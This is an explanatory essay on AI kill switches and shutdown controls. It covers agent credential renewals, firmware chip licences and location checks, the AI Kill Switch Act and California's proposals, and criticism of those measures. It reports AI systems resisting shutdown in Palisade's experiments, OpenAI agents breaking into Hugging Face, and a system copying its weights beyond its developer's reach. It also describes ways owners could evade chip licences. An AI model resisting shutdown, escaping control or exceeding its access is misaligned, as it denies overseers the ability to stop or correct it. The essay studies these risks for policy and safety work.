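Nobody can approve an agent every ten seconds, so a program has to send the heartbeats, which show only that the company's server is running. Renewals can express a person's judgement only if they come at a pace a person can keep up.

Deochake's design allows both. The access token can last 24 hours while the heartbeat controls the shorter delay. The purchasing manager could review the orders each afternoon before signing the next day's token, and the server could send heartbeats only while a signed token was in force.

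The trouble is that people forget, fall ill and change jobs. Suppose one person has to renew the agent every week and misses 5% of the deadlines. The chance that the agent gets through a year without a false stop is

0.95⁵² ≈ 7%

If any three of five people can renew the agent's authority, as with the vendor's signed updates, renewal fails in only about 0.12% of weeks, and the agent has about a 94% chance of getting through the year without a lapse. But three of the five must then withhold their signatures to stop the agent, so one worried person can no longer stop it just by staying silent. The company can restore that power by also letting any one of them send a stop order.

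*Dead-switches as AI safety tools* argues that investors and managers would readily accept such a switch, because they don't expect it to go off and can reset it if it does. That is plausible, but people who expect no trouble will also tend to renew without checking. A renewal is better evidence that someone checked if the person has to record something specific, such as this week's stock of glue, and the updater rejects a renewal that leaves it blank.

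A harder question is what happens to long-lived agents when the people responsible for them disappear. If the ownerless blockchain agents that Hu and Fangting describe had expiring credentials, they would lose their access when the last renewal ran out. This helps if nobody wants the agent any more, but the vendor of the purchasing agents has ten thousand customers. If it went bankrupt and its heartbeat server shut down, all their agents would stop within a minute, including those that were working well.

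Whoever can renew an agent's authority can also threaten to withhold renewal. A commenter on the essay worried that a person with access to the switch might blackmail the AI, and a vendor could threaten workshops that depend on its agents in the same way. Customers might insist on a second keyholder, such as a trustee who could take over renewals if the vendor failed. The trustee would need to see what the agents had been buying and be willing to let their authority lapse.

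## The view that the chips should hold the switch

On this view, the switch should be in the chips because every model needs a processor, even one that presents no credentials. When a chip stops computing, every model running on it stops, whatever its goals and however well it argues. The people who control the switch don't need the agent's consent or the cooperation of every wholesaler and bank it might deal with.

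The case also rests on how few companies can make advanced chips, whereas anybody can copy a file of weights. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point to TSMC for manufacturing, Nvidia for design, and ASML for the machines that chip factories use. They add that, as of 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced were high-end AI chips for data centres. Rules could cover those chips without affecting phones, cars or most computers.

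*Secure, Governable Chips*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in January 2024, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware (the low-level software built into a device) and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. Much of the technology is already in use. For example, iPhones block unauthorised apps, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

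CNAS was more concerned with smuggled chips than with runaway agents. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out. The same mechanism could also enforce other rules. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the report, told Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, that a protocol could allow a developer to deploy a model only after the model had scored well enough on a safety test.

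### Petrie's licence, step by step

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes the simplest version, which a manufacturer could send as a firmware update to chips it has already sold. The licence is a small file containing an allowance of clock cycles, the identity number of one chip, and a licence number. A regulator signs the file with its private key, and the firmware contains the matching public key.

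A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's work. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ of them. For a chip that ticks 1.7 billion times a second, that is

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 590,000 seconds

or just under a week. The chip goes through these steps:

1. It starts with a secure boot, which checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware. It also compares the firmware's version with a stored minimum that can only rise, so the owner can't go back to a version without licensing.
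2. It looks in its memory for a licence. The signature must be valid, the identity number must match, the allowance must be sensible, and the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before.
3. If no licence passes, the chip requests one and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, the chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

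The rising numbers prevent reuse, because a chip that has used licence 41 accepts only 42 and above. The identity number prevents an owner from using one licence on a thousand chips.

Petrie calls the scheme offline licensing because the chip never has to be on the internet. Its owner can email the identity number to the regulator and carry the licence to the chip by hand. The regulator stops the chip by not sending another licence, as with an expiring token. But here the verifier is in the same box as the agent, and the owner can open it.

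The used numbers are hard to record because the owner must not be able to erase them. Petrie suggests using the one-way fuses in which some chips already store the minimum firmware version, but guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each licence uses one fuse and a chip with 100 spare fuses has to last five years, or 260 weeks, each licence must cover at least 2.6 weeks, which lengthens the revocation delay. Power cuts use up fuses faster, because in the basic design a chip that switches off loses the rest of its licence.

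Alternatively, the chip could generate a random request each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. This needs no record of old licences, but somebody has to answer every request.

### Four weeks or two thousand years

A regulator could also count operations, the individual calculations that a chip performs. O'Gara and colleagues list several other candidates, including energy use and the amount of data moving between chips. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Since a week has 604,800 seconds, the chip needs

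604,800 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ operations

for a week at full speed.

An owner will want a few licences in store so that a late renewal doesn't interrupt work. If the owner has three spare weekly licences, and the regulator stops renewing just after the chip has started a fresh one, the chip can run for

1 + 3 = 4 weeks

after the decision, compared with 40 seconds for Deochake's heartbeat. Those weeks needn't start at once, either. Petrie's licence has no expiry date, so the owner can put the chip away and use the spare licences next year. Petrie's remedy is for regulators to demand signed evidence from the chip that it has used its old licences before they issue more. This keeps the store small but doesn't cancel what is in it.

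The four weeks also assume a chip that is busy day and night, as in a large training run. The furniture maker's purchasing agent works for a few minutes each evening. By a common rule of thumb, a language model performs about two operations per weight for every token it processes. If the agent's model has 30 billion weights and gets through 50,000 tokens a night, it needs

2 × (30 × 10⁹) × 50,000 = 3 × 10¹⁵ operations

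which is three seconds' work for this chip at full speed. The choice of meter then makes an enormous difference to how long the agent can continue on the four licences.

| What the meter counts | Training run, day and night | Purchasing agent, once a night |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 4 weeks | More than 2,000 years |
| Clock cycles, with the chip left on | 4 weeks | 4 weeks, or longer if the idle chip slows its clock |
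| Clock cycles, with the chip switched off after each order | Does not apply | 4 nights |

The last row follows from the rule that a chip loses the rest of its licence when it switches off. Petrie chose clock cycles because they track the time a chip is in use and every AI chip can count them. The table suggests a stronger reason to count cycles instead of operations, at least for released agents. A limit on operations hardly affects an agent that does little computing, however much harm its few decisions cause.

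Slowing a chip down, which O'Gara and colleagues mention as a milder sanction than a full stop, has the same weakness. A chip cut to 1% of its speed would be useless for training a large model, but it would only stretch the purchasing agent's three seconds to five minutes.

### Can it stop one agent?

Petrie's licence identifies a chip but not what runs on it. If the furniture maker owns one AI chip and uses it only to run its purchasing agent, the regulator can stop the agent by withholding that chip's licence. In a rented data centre, one chip may process requests from hundreds of customers, and the cloud company's software may move the agent's model to another chip at any time. To stop the agent there, the regulator would have to find every chip the model might use and stop other customers' work on those chips too.

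In *d/acc* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed that industrial-scale AI hardware should run only if it receives three signatures a week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every device, so nobody could authorise one machine without authorising them all. He wants this because purely legal rules tend to gain exemptions, especially for armed forces.

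He wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency, but would do so only if liability law proved too weak. The switch makes more sense if a dangerous agent has spread to unknown machines, since the authorities then have no list of chips to shut down. It would be too drastic for a problem as minor as surplus glue.

Missed deadlines add up here, as they did for the purchasing agent's weekly renewals. If each body misses 1% of its weekly deadlines by accident, independently of the others, the chance of a year without an unintended worldwide stop is

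0.99¹⁵⁶ ≈ 21%

since three bodies have to sign 52 times each. Two signatures out of three would be far more dependable, but no single body could then stop the hardware by not signing.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines chip licences with chip registers, customer checks and production limits in what it calls a "Compute Pause Button". A regulator or treaty body could refuse to renew a chip's licence if somebody had moved it to a prohibited country or if it was linked to a banned user. This is more selective than Buterin's scheme, but it selects chips only by owner and location. The system is also meant to prevent training runs above a set size, such as 10²⁵ operations. Running an already trained agent takes so little computation that it would never come near such a limit.

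Another of their mechanisms, model locking, comes closer to what a developer would want. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and only chips with the right key could run the model. If those chips had to renew the key regularly, the keyholder could retire one model and leave others running. But retiring a model would stop every agent built on it, including well-behaved ones in thousands of other workshops. Model locking also can't recall weights that somebody has already published without encryption. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that the remaining research will take one to five years.

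The most flexible proposal adds a second processor to supervise the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that produces verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, it would sit in a tamper-proof box with the chip and monitor every instruction and data transfer. In principle it could distinguish one workload from another, but it doesn't exist yet and would need several years of research.

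Even this processor would have trouble distinguishing two agents that use the same weights. The furniture maker's agent and a competitor's might differ only in their instruction files and the accounts they can use. To stop only one of them, the guarantee processor would have to read the model's input text or rely on someone outside to label it. CNAS argues that chip governance doesn't require secret monitoring, and Al Ramiah and colleagues want the guarantee processor to protect privacy. Avoiding secret monitoring and protecting privacy are both much easier if the chip only counts computations than if it has to recognise a particular customer's agent.

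### A defence designed for thousands of chips

Petrie accepts that people with physical access to a chip could attack its firmware licence, but he argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This is a good argument about training because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, leading developers typically use a very large number of advanced chips, for example more than 100,000. But an owner who wants to keep one agent running may need only one chip or a handful.

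The same difference in scale affects chips already sold. Suppose the number of AI chips in use doubles every year and every new one requires a licence. After three years, only one chip in eight is unlicensed, which might well be too few for the largest training runs of the day. But the number of unlicensed chips has fallen only as some wore out, and each one left can still run the models it could run when the rule began.

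Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to install the new firmware, or make it a condition of the warranty or of easier purchases in future. These measures might persuade a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but they would have little effect on an owner who bought smuggled ones. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of processors to 10,000 (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*).

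If a manufacturer signs flawed firmware, a licensed chip can run it indefinitely as long as the chip's stored minimum version permits it. The manufacturer can publish a fix, but the owner has to install it and raise the minimum, and an owner who benefits from the flaw has no reason to do so. CNAS's security module would block outdated firmware, but it would require new hardware.

The scheme also has two sets of keys to protect. Someone with the regulator's private key could issue licences, and someone with the manufacturer's could sign firmware that ignores them. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two out of three. This makes theft harder, as with the vendor's updates, but the manufacturer's key remains a single point of failure unless the manufacturer splits it too.

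O'Gara and colleagues explain that physical protection is difficult because chip security has mostly protected owners from intruders, whereas here the owner may be the attacker. They use CNAS's three categories of opponent: those who would spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery, those who would spend heavily but still want to avoid it, and those who would spend heavily and don't mind being discovered.

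CNAS proposes starting with chips on which tampering leaves permanent marks, backed by occasional inspections, and working towards chips that resist tampering altogether. It estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to achieve adequate protection. Inspections could deter a cloud company with a business to lose, but they are little use against the third group or when inspectors don't know where a chip is.

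Some chips would never need a licence. A US regulator can't require manufacturers such as Huawei in China to build a meter into their AI chips, although CNAS notes that only a few allied countries would have to agree for the rules to cover all the most advanced chips. The proposals also deliberately exclude most consumer hardware. Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending his scheme to home computers, and he counts this as a benefit.

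He also concedes that the scheme is a stopgap, because something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. Five years is a rough guess, but even if it takes ten, licensing large hardware can restrain any given level of capability only for a while. The scheme does not cover agents small enough to run on an office computer already.

The best reply is that these agents matter least. The most capable new models are likely to need data-centre chips, and Yudkowsky's argument about irretrievable failures is strongest for agents that could do the most damage. A chip licence could keep those agents stoppable for several years. This works only if the licensed chips are in place before the agent is released and the agent can't obtain unlicensed ones.

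### What Nvidia and Congress had done by December 2026

Petrie thought in 2024 that firmware licences could be ready within a year, partly because public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 chip already had the necessary security features. There are also commercial precedents, such as Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences that unlock extra features on a processor. But since 2024, Nvidia has introduced a way to locate its AI chips rather than firmware licences for them.

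A location check relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with its own private key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 20 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 10 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is no more than 2,000 kilometres away. Repeating the check from several servers can narrow down the area.

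Network congestion can only make the chip look further away than it is. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume the chip is in a forbidden location if the measurements can't rule that out. The method works only if the owner can't copy the chip's private key to a machine elsewhere. According to Transformer, researchers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips.

Nvidia's version is part of Fleet Intelligence, customer-installed monitoring software that it introduced in December 2025. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese report that draws on The Register, explains that each data-centre processor carries a digital certificate from the factory. The chip uses this certificate to sign readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, which go to Nvidia's servers for checking.

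Nvidia's GPU tracking was voluntary at first. Nvidia then made it a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that Nvidia extended the requirement to emerging cloud providers outside the United States on 30 November 2026. The software covers more than 100,000 processors, while O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the largest data centres then under construction would each hold hundreds of thousands.

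Nvidia, which has publicly opposed kill switches in its chips, presents Fleet Intelligence as a tool for monitoring and verification. The press accounts do not mention a compute allowance that runs out or a command that halts a processor. A regulator trying to stop a particular agent could use the tool to confirm that a chip was in the right building, but would need another way to identify the model running there and stop it.

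Congress has also focused on tracing chips. The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026. Reports differ on what that version requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a congressional press release, says the bill requires the Commerce Department to implement location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says it doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and that existing security practices can count as compliance. Both could be right if the bill requires companies to verify where their chips are but lets them choose how.

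By November the Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defence act, although the administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources who said that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the final text. They also said that the bill had changed little in the negotiations. Congress still had to pass the package. If the final text resembles the version that ZDNet Korea describes, American chip makers will have to report where their chips go but won't have to disable them.

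## Mandatory kill switches and the case against them

The Chip Security Act would help officials trace processors. Other American proposals from 2026 would require AI developers to keep a way to stop their own systems. Supporters of these proposals think developers will neglect a switch, or never build one, unless the law makes them.

Part of the argument for a mandate is that developers may not install a switch voluntarily if others would bear most of the loss from a disaster. Suppose a reliable switch costs a developer $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster by one percentage point. It prevents an expected loss of $50 million a year, well above its cost. But if customers and bystanders would bear nine-tenths of the loss, the developer spends $10 million to save itself $5 million. It also loses revenue whenever it uses the switch, while its competitors keep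 selling.

The developers' own policies give this some support. According to Perez, no leading developer's safety framework commits the developer to building systems that can be interrupted, and none provides for halting a model that is already running. OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule for suspicious activity only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Perez also had two language models from rival laboratories classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene but no clear authority. With vehicles, robots and agents, the means were mostly missing. A law could address the first problem by giving somebody the authority to intervene, and the second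 by requiring developers to build the means. The 80% figure is a poor guide to agents, though, because the more autonomous systems were stopped more often.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It applies to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Its duties fall on companies that run such a system, or a product that incorporates one, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

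The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring these companies to keep four abilities: to stop the model producing output, to end users' access, to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and to shut the system down. Companies would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of these events outside structured testing:

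- Somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

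If the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, he or she may order the company to use any of the four abilities in proportion to the incident. The company must then preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it has complied. Officials check compliance by audit or inspection.

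A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million for defying an emergency order. For a company that earns just the qualifying $500 million a year, the larger fine is about 15 times its daily revenue from the system. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could defy an order and pay the fine with less than 15% of its daily revenue. The Attorney General could also take the company to court.

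The bill may not cover the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the OpenAI agents began their attack inside a test, using a model the company hadn't released. Lawyers could argue about whether the test was still "structured" once the agents were on the open internet. The model's unreleased status is a bigger obstacle to applying the bill, which deals with systems a company offers to others.

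On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats take control of the House and Lieu becomes chair of their caucus.

### The Senate bill and California's order

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would let the companies decide whether to press the button. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay.

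Two days later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on AI oversight. The order doesn't require a kill switch, although the headline of *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "advancing creation of a 'kill switch'". It asked officials and outside experts to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory switch, with ongoing checks by independent verifiers, would be feasible and effective, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

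Their report recommended a mandatory kill switch. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down, and would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. State officials could order a shutdown if a company failed to act. By late November Newsom's staff had drafted legislation, which he wanted lawmakers to pass within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

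California's demonstration requirement would fill a gap in the federal bill, which provides for an audit after an emergency order but doesn't itself require regular tests. Without them, a company could keep a switch for years and discover only in an emergency that a software change had disconnected it.

### Copies that the developer no longer controls

All these proposals are easiest to apply to a model on its developer's own servers. Copies running elsewhere are harder to stop, so it matters whether each proposal's duty to stop a model extends to them.

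California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown". Publishers of open weights objected that they couldn't shut down copies running on other people's machines. The final text limited the requirement to models and altered versions that the developer controlled. It also required large computing centres to be able to shut down what their customers were running, which would have covered some copies outside the developer's control. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security.

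The AI Kill Switch Act neither states such a limit nor expressly extends beyond it. It requires a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". If that means the company's own service, the requirement excludes copies running elsewhere. If it means the model wherever it runs, a developer that has published the weights can't comply, and the rule amounts to a ban on publishing them. The bill requires the Secretary to consider how companies make weights available when updating its definitions, so officials would have to choose between these readings. Lieu seems to have hosted models in mind. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he ties the urgency to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", whose developers don't release the weights.

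The bill treats a system's unauthorized access to its own weights as a loss-of-control scenario. The Secretary could respond with an emergency order, but only to the company. If the system had already copied its weights to a machine abroad, the copy would still be running after the company had shut down its own servers, preserved its records and confirmed that it had complied.

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Copies outside the developer's control |
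|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Developer, or computing centre for its customers | Only those in large computing centres |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | Developer or Secretary of Homeland Security | Unclear, and left to later rules |
| AI Emergency Button Act (fast track blocked) | Developer | Unclear, since Kennedy ties the duty to selling a model |
| California's recommendations (not yet law) | Developer or state officials | An escaped copy could justify an order, but somebody would have to be able to carry it out |

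Perez compares the problem to stopping a train. A rule can't change the physics that determines how long a train takes to stop, but it can require better brakes, as Congress did in 1893, or limit the train's speed and keep it further from the one ahead, so that it can stop in time. Similarly, a legislature can't make published weights recallable, but it can regulate whether a developer publishes them, what permissions an agent may hold, and which cloud companies must cut it off. Perez therefore recommends a duty to maintain a stop wherever somebody can halt an agent, and an emergency power over the infrastructure it uses.

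International radio law takes this approach to satellites. The Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, require every space station to carry devices that let its operator end its transmissions immediately by remote command. Engineers must install these devices before launch, while they can still reach the equipment. The American version also mentions battery life and timing devices as ways to ensure that transmissions end.

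Those alternatives can matter when the command equipment required by the rule fails, as it did on the communications satellite Galaxy 15. In April 2010 the satellite stopped responding to its operator, Intelsat, and drifted towards other satellites' positions with its transmitter still on. Intelsat regained control in December, after the battery had run down and the electronics had reset. AI developers face a harder problem, because people can copy an agent and launch it from a laptop.

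### Would a mandate make anyone safer?

Critics doubt that a legal duty would improve on what companies do already. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut an AI system down. But he thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill to solve such problems quickly. He also expects companies to build only what satisfies the regulator, when they might otherwise have competed on safety.

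This is a real risk if regulators require only that a switch exists, but a smaller one if they test how well it works. They could require a company to stop a sample of accounts within ten minutes, and shorten the limit as companies improve. Competition on safety also hasn't yet produced the commitments that Perez looked for.

Paul objected in the Senate to the breadth of the requirement. He said AI will be in search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. Lieu and Moran's revenue test resolves much of this objection, since a clinic doesn't earn $500 million from a model. But a large medical software company might, if it built its product on a covered model and sold that product as a hosted service. A clinic with no duties of its own would still lose the software if the government stopped the model behind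 it.

### A switch that attackers could use

In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Some American policymakers were then calling for such controls in chips, and Chinese officials had summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its chips already contained them. Reber argued that a permanent control the owner can't remove is a vulnerability that hackers and hostile states will look for. He distinguished it from features like remote wiping on a phone, which the owner chooses to use, and warned that hardware switches would damage trust in American technology.

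His historical example was the Clipper chip, a 1993 American government design that encrypted telephone calls but let officials recover the keys. It is a good example because the design already included the obvious remedy, which was to split every key between two federal agencies so that a thief would have to steal from both. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a flaw in the chip's checking procedure that let users keep the encryption while defeating official access. Dividing the keys, as the agent vendor did by requiring three signatures out of five, protects against a stolen key but not against a mistake in the device that checks it.

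The statement is persuasive about chips, which are hard to repair once sold and may be used in hospitals, banks and power companies all over the world. A single flaw could affect all of them. The statement is much less persuasive as an argument against the AI Kill Switch Act, which doesn't require anything in hardware. A company that hosts a model can already turn it off, and so could an intruder with its administrators' powers. The mandate might still make an attack quicker by combining scattered controls into one.

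A developer can limit that danger by separating the controls. One employee's credentials might be enough to suspend a single account, while a complete shutdown needs several people. An intruder who stole those credentials could stop the furniture maker's purchasing agent but not every agent built on the same model. A complete shutdown then takes longer, which matters if the developer needs one within minutes.

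### Abuse by whoever holds it

A government could also use a lawful switch for unlawful or petty reasons, such as punishing a company that had criticised it or helping a competitor. Thierer thinks the bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve the problem it addresses.

The definition of a loss-of-control scenario makes this objection stronger. It requires a goal that the developer or operator didn't intend, but no injury or minimum loss. The purchasing agent might qualify if it ran on a covered model and insisted on full shelves after the company had asked for low stock. Large models do something unintended every day, so a Secretary who wanted a pretext could usually find one quickly.

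The bill's safeguards come mostly after the order. The order must be proportionate, and the Secretary must report to Congress, although the bill sets no deadline for the report. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as denied. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill doesn't set an end date for an order or say what would justify lifting it.

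California's plan would set tighter limits on emergency orders. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control before issuing an order. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

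The danger these rules address exists even without a kill-switch law. The government based its June 2026 order to Anthropic on export controls. Perez reports that the government never published the order, and that it cited a way around the models' safeguards without disclosing a specific security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, already known, and had caused no demonstrated harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. A statute with a clear trigger and prompt review would improve on how the government handled that order. However, the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the export-control power in place, so officials could still use it to avoid the new procedure.

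Kennedy's bill avoids government abuse by leaving the switch with the companies. But that leaves the decision to people who lose money by shutting a system down, which is the problem a mandate was supposed to solve. It would be better to divide the authority. For example, officials might be able to suspend a single account for a day or two on their own, but need an independent technical body to agree to a complete shutdown.

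### People who depend on the agent

A justified stop can still hurt people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic's withdrawal in June cut off every customer. The next model withdrawn might be scheduling operations in a hospital or balancing the load on a power grid.

Whether a switch does more good than harm depends on how often people use it wrongly and what that costs. It is worth having, leaving aside its upkeep, if

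p × s × H > q × F

where p is the yearly chance of a disaster that calls for a stop, s the chance that the stop works, H the harm it would then prevent, q the yearly chance of a wrongful stop, and F the harm that causes. Suppose a disaster would cost $50 billion, the switch works half the time, and there is a 10% chance each year of a wrongful stop costing $2 billion. The switch is worthwhile if the chance of a disaster is above 0.8% a year. If better preparation cuts the cost of a wrongful stop to $200 million, the threshold falls to 0.08%. For copies that the switch can't reach, s is zero, and no level of danger makes it worthwhile.

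Narrow stops are one way to reduce F. The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to be able to suspend individual accounts and patterns of use, which might have spared most customers in June. Under the Act, the Secretary must also consider milder steps, such as slowing a system or disabling one capability, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but does not have to act on either.

The other way is a safe fallback state. Perez draws a comparison with chemical plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the leak operators want to prevent, so staff stop the equipment in a set order. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems in a way that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". For the purchasing agent, a safe state might mean letting confirmed deliveries arrive, placing no new orders, and giving the clerk a list of what is running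 low.

The American bill mentions moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version may have the same fault, and if it does, the work has to go to a different system or a person. The customer has to prepare that alternative, because the developer doesn't know how a particular hospital schedules its operations. The bill's duties fall on the developer, which must warn users of a stop where practicable but doesn't have to find out whether they can manage without the agent.

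## How easily could an agent evade a correction channel?

A switch required by law protects nobody if the agent carries on after someone uses it. The agent might resist by continuing after it is told to stop, or it might do without whatever the company took away. If the furniture maker tells its purchasing agent to stop and the agent buys one last batch of glue, it has resisted. But if the company cancels the agent's token and the agent keeps buying through an account of its own, it doesn't need to resist, because the company no longer controls anything the agent uses.

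Researchers can measure resistance by ordering a model to stop and watching what it does. Independence is harder to measure because it depends on how skilled the agent is, what it owns, and who is willing to serve it.

### Palisade's maths problems

The best-known resistance test comes from Palisade Research, an American AI safety group. According to Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the models received a warning that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

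Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs when they were instructed to solve the problems and given no reason to put the shutdown first. When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was told that the shutdown mattered even if the task was unfinished, and to 2% when it was told that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

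Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports nearly the opposite for Grok 4. In a 2025 update from Palisade, an instruction with the same kind of priority clause raised the model's resistance to shutdown from 93% to 97%. The instruction's placement may explain the difference. Palisade tested instructions both in the user's message and in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. If so, the same instruction can work in one place and fail in the other, and a developer would have to test the exact wording and placement it plans to use.

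### Survival, or a job to finish

Some press reports took these results as signs of a survival drive. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested a simpler explanation, that the models had guessed wrong about which of two conflicting instructions took priority, finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. According to Thorstad, resistance vanished in three leading models when the team also told them how to shut themselves down, and again when it told them that a more capable system would replace them. A model that valued its own existence should have resisted being replaced.

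Palisade thinks the most likely cause of this behaviour is training that rewards some models more for completing tasks than for following instructions carefully. It doesn't claim a survival drive either. In an update reported by Live Science, it said that ambiguous instructions and survival behaviour "can't be the whole explanation".

The dispute is therefore mainly about how reassuring the results are. If a clear instruction removes the resistance, developers can write that instruction. But a model that gets round a shutdown to finish some maths has behaved much as Soares and colleagues predicted in 2015. Their prediction required only a task that shutdown would interrupt, not a will to live. Developers can write rules for the shutdowns they anticipate, but not for every obstacle an agent may meet.

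Thorstad is cautious about drawing wider conclusions because the experiments used a single task that involved no serious harm, and only Grok 4 kept resisting after the instructions became clear. He thinks most of the results from the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems right for models pursuing a goal that a user has just typed in. The experiments can't show how a model would treat the same instructions while pursuing a goal it had picked up in training, because nobody gave these models such a goal.
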